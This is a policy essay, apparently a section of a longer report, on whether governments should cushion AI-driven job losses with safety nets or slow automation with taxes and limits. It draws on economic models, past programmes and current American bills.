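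Private funders have moved faster. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that a new nonprofit, RAISE US, has more than $500 million for education and training, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The sum is large for pilot projects, but it would provide only about $110 for each worker displaced in the peak year of Levy Yeyati's slower transition. The group's most valuable contribution may be evidence about which programmes deserve public money.

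Singapore had no general unemployment benefit until April 2025, when the government introduced payments of up to S$6,000 over six months for lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs involuntarily. The payments fall from S$1,500 in the first month to S$750 in the last three, and recipients have to look for work or train. Although the scheme wasn't designed for mass displacement by AI, the government can now expand it in a crisis instead of having to create one from scratch.

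Other countries may have more reason to build up household savings. Greenberg Gelbwaser (2025), a former chief economist of Israel's finance ministry, compares OECD countries and finds that policies to increase people's income from capital would probably help most where savings are low, social protection is limited and the population is ageing. Self-employed people are a particular priority in some of these countries because they have little access to welfare. But households with little to save are also the hardest to turn into investors, unless the government makes the deposits.

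### Too early to know, too late to change

Almost all of these plans face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

A government that prepared in 2015 for the automation that experts then expected might have focused on truck drivers and factory workers. It would have had little to offer the young programmers and customer service representatives whose employment has since fallen behind. But if a government waits until AI has transformed most industries, companies will have reorganised around the technology, and the people who gained will have money to defend the arrangement.

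The dilemma is weaker for safety nets than for the technology. Faster payments and reliable records of who needs help are useful in a recession, a pandemic, or an AI transition, whether gradual or abrupt. An automatic trigger also lets people agree on a rule in advance, while agreement is easy, and apply it when the evidence arrives. Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct, and by that standard a general benefit is a safer early investment than a training centre for one occupation. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace of displacement is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

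Some opponents doubt that the programmes would work at all. Solon and Gramm (2026) argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions of people idle. The mixed record of federal retraining supports part of their case. The pandemic record gives less support to their claim about idleness, at least for temporary benefits.

### Voters and future parliaments

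Even a well-designed plan has to compete with needs that voters can already see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who fund new unemployment software before an AI disruption may likewise get no credit from voters, even if it works.

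AI could be a partial exception because voters already expect harm. In polling that Kinder cites, nearly eight in ten Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. In an October poll that Blake reports, a similar share called protecting workers extremely or very important. Neither question was about accepting a higher tax or giving up another programme, so the answers are better evidence of demand for protection than of willingness to pay for it.

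Later governments can also undo what earlier ones built. Britain introduced Child Trust Funds for children born from September 2002, usually with a deposit of £250 and twice that for poorer families. After the financial crisis, a new government stopped the payments for children born from January 2011, but children who already had accounts kept them. A repeal can end future deposits without taking what people already own, which is a good reason to make larger deposits early.

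A public fund gives people less protection if politicians decide each year how much it pays. Alaska has sent its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, with oil income down, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The fund itself survived, but each person received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

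*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) suggests having labour unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that these programmes have organised defenders. Running them would bring unions into contact with workers throughout the country, and unions whose members used the system every day would have good reason to resist cuts. But the arrangement would be hard to pass in a country where many employers and legislators oppose stronger unions, and a union could still lose influence if most of its members no longer had jobs and so could not strike.

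### What can wait for better AI?

If AI soon becomes much better than people at designing policies, governments could wait and ask it for help with these difficulties. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, searching by hand for new medicines makes little sense if an AI will soon do the same work far faster.

They identify several situations in which waiting fails:

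- The problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. A small group could seize power with moderately capable AI and then control the more capable systems that follow.
- The opportunity closes early, as with a deal to share the gains.
- The solution includes delays that intelligence cannot remove, such as negotiating a treaty, training people or replacing elected officials.
- Early work determines whether decision-makers can use AI advice and who else has access to it.

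MacAskill and Moorhouse write mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade or less, rather than about safety nets. But their conditions separate quite well the proposals here that could be left to later AI from those that couldn't. Later AI could improve benefit formulas, rewrite old software and match people to training, but it cannot give a three-year-old investment 30 years of growth or persuade a company that has already won to give up its profits. It could design a fair tax, but by then those who would have to pay it might have enough influence to block it.

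AI good enough to replace many office workers could arrive before AI that governments trust to run a benefits office. People who lost their jobs in between would need institutions that already worked.

### Could AI speed up government as well?

AI will shorten some steps of government work more than others. It could help programmers replace software from the 1970s, and it could read documents in many languages, answer claimants' questions at any hour and draft a bill in minutes. Old software and overloaded phone lines were bottlenecks in the pandemic.

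Deciding claims quickly is dangerous if the decisions are wrong. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to detect fraud in unemployment claims and let it decide many cases without human review. A later state review of about 22,000 of these decisions found that 93% were wrong. Today's AI is far more capable than that software, but agencies still need to check its decisions and give people a way to appeal. Criminals can also use AI to produce false identities faster than before.

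Officials' limited access to AI is another obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that procurement rules and worries about data kept American and British civil servants in sensitive areas from easily using the best publicly available models. Some decision-makers might not trust the models' advice even if they could get it. Governments could reduce these delays now by changing the rules, negotiating confidentiality agreements with AI companies and training staff.

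Steps that require people to agree are the hardest to speed up. Congress passed the pandemic benefits quickly without modern AI because nearly everyone accepted that the need was urgent. Wyden's proposals have been pending for years, although their text is ready. The draft would give states until January 2028 to comply with its main benefit standards. Some states may need to pass new laws of their own, and the Texas legislature normally meets only once every two years.

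Suppose half of the 30 months needed to launch a benefit programme goes on work that AI can do ten times faster, and the other half on negotiation, legal deadlines and human review. The launch would then take 16.5 months. A new programme would still miss the first 31% of Levy Yeyati's 4.4-year transition, whereas with today's methods it would miss only the first 17% of the 14.6-year one. Even if AI did its half instantly, the launch would take 15 months.

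## Would slowing deployment work better than cushioning its effects?

If a new benefit takes more than a year to launch even with AI's help, a government might do better to slow the displacement of workers. Several economists have modelled this choice and concluded that a temporary tax on automation would help. In their models, though, a government would not need to slow automation if it could identify every displaced worker and fully replace their lost income.

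### Workers who cannot borrow

Displaced workers often earn much less for some years before their earnings partly recover. Many would like to borrow against their later income, but lenders are wary of people without a steady job. Few can sell shares instead, because the richest 10% of American households own almost all the equity in US firms. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show that firms automate too fast under these conditions.

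Firms use the market interest rate to compare money now with money later. At 4%, $100 now is worth as much to a firm as $104 next year. A displaced worker who has run out of savings might give up $130 next year to have $100 now. Automation lowers her income most in the years when she is short of money, but a firm deciding when to automate has no reason to consider that.

This argument does not depend on a preference for equality. Beraja and Zorzi find that a tax on automation is worthwhile even when they weight people's welfare so that the government gains nothing from redistribution itself. In the simple version of their model, combining the tax with some help changing jobs can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

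They then fitted a fuller version to American wages since 1980, with unemployment benefits and a progressive income tax already in place. Left alone, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy stretches this to 22 years, with a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. (These figures come from the journal version, which appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025. A 2023 draft had 15 years instead of 16.)

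In this fuller version, some people do lose. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19% and new generations 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. For someone who spends $60,000 a year, the overall gain is worth $120 a year and the displaced workers' gain $480. These amounts are small, but the policy closes more than half of the welfare gap between displaced workers and the rest.

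Beraja and Zorzi also compared the tax with a wage supplement for displaced workers. To help these workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to give the average one about $20,000 in total. They point out that this would vastly exceed the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance. But that programme was tiny, so a country could afford to spend many times as much.

### A temporary tax on adoption

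In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) recommend a similar tax for a different reason. In their model, workers are equally well off until a new technology happens to replace some of them. A tax that slows adoption works a little like insurance against having chosen the wrong occupation.

If software can do an hour of a clerk's work for $20, no employer will pay a clerk more than that. A 10% tax on the software would raise its cost to $22, and the clerk's wage could rise to $22. Firms that still preferred the software would pay $2 an hour in tax, which the government could share among households.

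Using evidence on routine jobs in the United States, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the incomes of workers in jobs that machines could do fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and fully recovered only by 2025. Workers left these jobs at a rate of 2.7% a year, so about three-quarters would still have been there after ten years. The best policy in the model is a tax on automation of 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, followed by a long phase-out. It would have turned a welfare loss of 1–3% for these workers into a gain of up to 1%.

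For the China shock, the same method gives a tax of 5–10% on Chinese imports in the 1990s, which would have helped much less. The affected workers were only 1.6% of the American workforce, but they lost the equivalent of 9.5–12% of their welfare. The tax would have reduced that loss to just under 9%. When losses are this concentrated, slowing the shock does not replace direct help for the affected workers.

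The tax remains worthwhile even if the government also makes benefits more generous. Unemployment insurance pays people regardless of why they lost their jobs, whereas the tax raises pay specifically in occupations being automated. Lehr and Restrepo accept that supporting only the workers affected by automation would be better, because it would not discourage useful automation. But governments may find it too expensive to identify those workers, as the petitions under Trade Adjustment Assistance suggest.

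#### Colombia's tariffs

Governments sometimes choose the speed of a shock. Colombia opened its economy to imports in 1990 and made most of its tariff cuts within two years. Wages fell in the industries that lost protection, but Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only about 3% of workers in those industries left each year. They calculate that Colombia should still have had a quarter of its original tariffs in 2000. Cutting tariffs as fast as it did would have made sense only if about 20% of workers had left each year.

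Colombia could have followed this advice easily, because customs officers were already collecting the tariffs. A government that wants to control the pace of AI deployment first has to create a policy tool for doing so.

#### Slower adoption or slower progress?

Lehr and Restrepo distinguish between taxing a technology and having a worse one. If the clerk's software were less efficient and cost $22 an hour instead of $20, the clerk would earn the same $22 as under the tax. But the extra $2 would pay for more computing instead of going to the government. Slower progress therefore protects wages at a much higher cost to everyone else than a tax does.

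They found no gain from slower technological progress in either the automation case or the trade case, even without a tax on adoption. With the best tax in place, faster progress is always good in their model. This counts against halting AI research as a way to protect jobs, though people may have other reasons for wanting a halt.

Lehr and Restrepo assume that technology improves at a pace that doesn't depend on how firms use it. That assumption fits AI less well, because AI companies pay for some of their research with revenue from customers and learn from how people use their systems. A tax on using AI would therefore probably slow its progress somewhat, as well as its deployment.

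### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give another reason firms might automate too much. Displaced workers have less to spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

In a hypothetical industry of seven competing firms, a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same job for 30. A laid-off worker recovers 30 of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the other 70 on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore saves the firm 70 but costs the industry 35 in sales. The firm bears only a seventh of that loss, or 5, so it gains 65 while the industry as a whole gains 35. With each further task harder to automate than the last, the firms would automate nearly twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined profit.

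A tax of 30 per automated task would make each firm bear the whole loss. A universal basic income would not change the outcome, because people receive it whether or not a firm automates, so replacing one more worker saves the firm just as much as before. A profit tax takes the same share whatever the firm decides, so its most profitable choice stays the same.

Support for displaced workers helps in this model because it keeps them spending. If it replaced their whole income, the excess automation would disappear. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think excess automation is the more realistic case, since displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses of pay.

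The paper shows how such a trap could work, but it does not show that real economies are in one. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their additional profit in the industry, which exaggerates the loss of demand. Real owners would spend some of it and invest more, for example in data centres, and central banks can support spending in a slump. When the two economists let owners spend, the problem shrinks but usually remains. They did not fit the model to data, so their illustrative numbers are no guide to how high a real tax should be.

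### Changing the direction instead

A government could also leave the speed of deployment alone and try to influence what kind of AI companies build. According to *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), how good a technology is for workers depends on whether it complements labour, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much labour goes into the goods it helps to produce. A 2021 draft by Korinek and Stiglitz gives the example of intelligent assistants that make people more productive.

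They find that steering is worth more when the safety net is less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the value of steering first rises and then falls, and once it starts to fall the government should rely more on redistribution. Steering therefore suits the earlier part of a transition. Somebody also has to predict which technologies will complement workers, and Smith and other critics of *We Must Act Now* doubt anyone can.

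In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. This may happen only once AI can replace people across many cognitive tasks, whereas Lehr and Restrepo's tax is highest at the start. The timing differs partly because Lehr and Restrepo want to ease a temporary adjustment, while the later tax responds to a change in which kind of work pays better.

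*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) argues for relying on cushioning. In its model, AI replaces some workers and complements others. As total output grows, a government can always tax the complemented workers enough to hold the replaced workers' pay at its old level and still leave the complemented workers better off. But once AI is productive enough, the tax rate needed keeps rising throughout the transition, so the replaced workers would gradually fall behind under a fixed rate.

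### How far do the models reach?

Beraja and Zorzi's estimates, like Lehr and Restrepo's, are based on machines and software that spread over decades and took over some of workers' tasks. These estimates are a reasonable guide to the early years of an AI transition, when displaced customer service staff can still find other work.

These papers are a much poorer guide to the end of the transition. Beraja and Zorzi's case for a tax depends on workers who expect to earn more later but cannot borrow against that income. If workers have no later job, they have no future income to borrow against, and a loan would only leave them in debt. Lehr and Restrepo assume that new technology raises everyone's real wages in the long run. If machines eventually do nearly all work, a temporary tax only delays the loss of income.

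In Lehr and Restrepo's model, 2.7% of people leave a shrinking occupation each year, however many others are leaving, so only 8% would get out during a 3-year transition. The model leaves out queues for retraining, and including them would strengthen the case for slowing deployment. But nobody has estimated the best tax for a transition this fast, and it would be a mistake to assume that 10% is still about right.

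### What governments are trying

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies on AI and work into four groups. "Brakes" slow the automation of jobs, "steers" influence the choices of workers and employers, "buffers" are the safety net, and "shifts" are deeper changes such as a shorter working week or shared ownership of wealth. Brakes target job automation rather than AI use in general, so a hospital could use as much AI as it liked to help its nurses but would face limits on replacing them.

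American states have already adopted some brakes, mostly in health care, education and creative work. Other proposals are much broader.

| Measure | Status | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals | Illinois law, 2025 | Automation of particular jobs |
| Human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as health insurance claims | California law, 2024, with versions in other states | Full automation of those decisions |
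| Assessment of the effects on workers before an employer introduces new technology | Bills in several states | Hasty automation |
| Tax on large AI companies, rising with unemployment | Bill in the House, August 2026 | Use of AI in general |
| Moratorium on new data centres | Passed in New York, with a national bill in Congress | Growth in computing power |

Many of the state laws are meant mainly to protect patients and customers, and any jobs they save are a side effect. Bills in New York, Maine, Texas and Connecticut would extend bans to other occupations, including teachers and commercial truck drivers. Unions can also negotiate limits on AI, as Hollywood screenwriters did after their 2023 strike. But fewer than 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings reports that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be in one.

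#### Anthropic's condition

The AI company Anthropic says it would back official rules and incentives to control how quickly firms displace workers if unemployment reached about 10%, the second tier of its framework. It does not specify a tax or a limit. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors that didn't.

The condition fits poorly with the models. Beraja and Zorzi's tax reduces investment in automation mainly during the first decade, and Lehr and Restrepo's is also highest early on. By the time unemployment reaches 10%, many firms will have installed the systems and dismissed the staff, and slowing further automation will not bring those jobs back. Waiting does avoid taxing useful technology to prevent mass displacement that may never happen. An AI company also has an obvious interest in waiting.

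#### Would the proposed taxes slow anything?

Most of the AI taxes before Congress are meant mainly to raise money. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), for example, describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly to use technology companies' profits to address job losses. But Greg Casar, the lead sponsor of the House bill, wrote in The American Prospect that its tax should "slow down job loss" as well as pay for new jobs.

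At its starting rates, the tax would do very little to slow job loss. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year and AI services costing $6,000 can do the same work. A 3% tax on those services adds $180, so the employer still saves almost $54,000. According to Osmonbekov, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo has said his firm would pay a 10% tax, but even that would add only $600. The tax would have to be 900% to make the AI services cost as much as the employee.

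Lehr and Restrepo's 10% tax matters in their model because many of the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace. That was often true of industrial equipment but may not be true of AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas base their tax on the lost wage instead of the price of the software. With their illustrative numbers and many competing firms, it would come to about $21,000 for this job, more than a hundred times the charge under the House bill.

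Governments could begin by removing tax breaks for automation. Beraja and Zorzi note that the American tax system favours automation over employing people, and that South Korea has reduced its tax credits for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, cite research suggesting that the Korean policy, often described as the first robot tax, may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. Ending a tax credit does not require officials to decide which layoffs AI caused, but it cannot slow automation much once AI costs a tenth as much as a worker.

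### Measuring automation and catching evasion

AI companies already count the tokens that large customers use, because they charge by the token. A tax on tokens is therefore fairly easy to collect, but it applies to all use, whether or not that use displaces workers. Software that helps a nurse write up her notes may use as many tokens as software that replaces a clerk. A tax on replacement would exempt the nurse's software, but someone would have to determine which software replaces workers.

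Faivre and Cen expect that a government taxing AI's electricity would struggle even to decide what counts as AI. Search engines, for example, use electricity to produce results that people may later use to train AI models, and the government would have to decide whether to tax that electricity. It would also have to choose whether to tax the company that builds a model, the one that uses it, or the owner of the data centre.

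Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to tax because no seller counts the tokens. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company using such a model to reduce workforce costs would pay the tax itself. Officials would then have to establish why a firm employs fewer people, which was already difficult when the cause was imported furniture. A firm that leaves vacancies unfilled could say that business was slow.

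Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are more optimistic. Tax authorities, unlike rival firms, can demand reports from firms and compare them with payroll records and purchases of AI services. A rough estimate would also be good enough in their model, because a tax slightly too high or too low still removes most of the loss.

Companies can easily obey rules that require human involvement without keeping many jobs. An insurer could have one employee approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour and dismiss the rest of the department. English landlords similarly ploughed a single furrow across a pasture to satisfy the laws against enclosure. A regulator could set a minimum time for each decision, but that would force people to work slowly even where the AI was more accurate.

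Companies can also move the computing to a place with lower taxes. A government can prevent this by taxing AI services where the customer is, as it does with value-added tax. But a company could still avoid the tax by moving the whole job abroad. A bank that faced a high tax on AI for its call centre could hire a foreign firm that uses untaxed AI to answer the calls.

### Slowing down alone

Voluntary restraint is unlikely to last among competing firms. In the layoff-trap model, each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do, and no firm can see exactly how much its rivals have automated. Even if firms kept an agreement, it would achieve little unless nearly all of them joined. If there were many firms and half of them kept to a pact, they would remove about half of their own excess automation and none of their rivals', which is about a quarter of the total.

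A national law solves this problem within one country, but countries also compete with each other. The competitive pressure is greatest for services that customers can buy from abroad, such as software, accounting and telephone support. It is much weaker for hospitals, schools and local government, because people need them nearby.

Unfortunately, this makes deployment easiest to slow in places like hospitals and schools, which are slow to adopt technology anyway. A rapid transition would probably begin in lightly regulated office work, where slowing deployment in one country might only move the automation, along with the profits and tax revenue, to another.

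Rivalry between states is less of an obstacle to slowing deployment if the restriction is narrow. A country that taxes the replacement of office workers with AI can still develop AI for defence or science. A moratorium on data centres affects office work, defence and science alike, so a government that fears falling behind a rival has much more reason to resist it.

### What delay costs

Slower deployment also postpones the benefits. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so if AI would eventually raise it by 10%, delaying that gain by one year would cost about $3 trillion. In both of Levy Yeyati's transitions, 28% of the workforce is displaced as adoption goes from 10% to 90%. In the United States, that would be about 48 million people, and the lost $3 trillion could pay each of them more than $60,000.

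That comparison is unfair to a well-designed tax, which mainly stops projects that barely save money and so gives up much less than the average gain. The government would also have to collect the money for the payments from those who profited and find the right people to pay. But the calculation is a strong argument against blanket delay in any country with a reasonably good safety net. The larger AI's benefits turn out to be, the less it costs to compensate people relative to making everyone wait.

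Some benefits do not appear in output. If AI leads to better medicines, patients who die during a delay cannot benefit from them. A government could exempt medical research from a tax or limit, but companies would then have a reason to describe other work as medical.

Abrupt limits could cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent. WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide moratorium on data centres to allow time for research and public input. In *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*, Tangermann (2026) reports that an interviewer told Sanders that stopping all AI data centres would immediately put the country into recession. Sanders replied that the companies should perhaps have thought of that before investing so much.

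The interviewer's claim was not a forecast, and halting construction of new data centres would be milder than closing every existing one. But construction workers would lose jobs immediately. If a recession did follow, firms might also automate, since they have tended to delay layoffs from automation until downturns, and existing data centres would still be running the AI they needed.

### A brake also takes time to build

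A policy to slow deployment needs preparation, even though it appeals to people who think a safety net would not be ready in time. The government has to define what it is taxing or limiting, collect data from firms, train inspectors and settle disputes. If it starts this work when displacement is already rapid, the policy may take effect only after most of the automation has happened.

Taxes have some advantages here. Tax agencies and companies already know how to assess, pay and audit them. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax laws with a simple majority in the Senate, while most other laws need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome opposition. If the tax falls on large AI suppliers, officials also deal with far fewer companies than if they had to inspect every employer.

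A low tax could therefore be useful even if it slowed nothing at first. It would create registers, tax returns and experienced auditors, so a later parliament could raise the rate without designing a new system. The House bill would do roughly this by raising its rate as unemployment rises, although unemployment is a late and incomplete signal. The rate of displacement would be a better trigger if governments could measure it.

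The form of the tax also matters, because firms that expect a future charge on installing automation have a reason to install it sooner. A yearly charge on using AI gives them much less reason to rush, since they would owe it no matter when they installed the system.

Better measurement would help whichever approach a government chose. Anthropic supports compulsory reporting and also suggests tracking how productivity differs between firms that use AI a lot and those that use it little. The government could use the same data to decide where to send retraining money and when to start or stop slowing deployment.

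Ending a slowdown policy may be the hardest part. Lehr and Restrepo's tax on automation is still at 1% after 35 years, even with the fastest phase-out, so successive parliaments would have to keep lowering it on schedule. People whose jobs it protected would have good reason to oppose each cut. About 24% of American workers, for example, hold a professional licence or certificate, and most licensing rules remain despite evidence, cited by Anthropic, that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without comparable benefits. A pacing law could instead expire after a few years unless parliament voted to renew it, so those who wanted to keep it would have to make the case.
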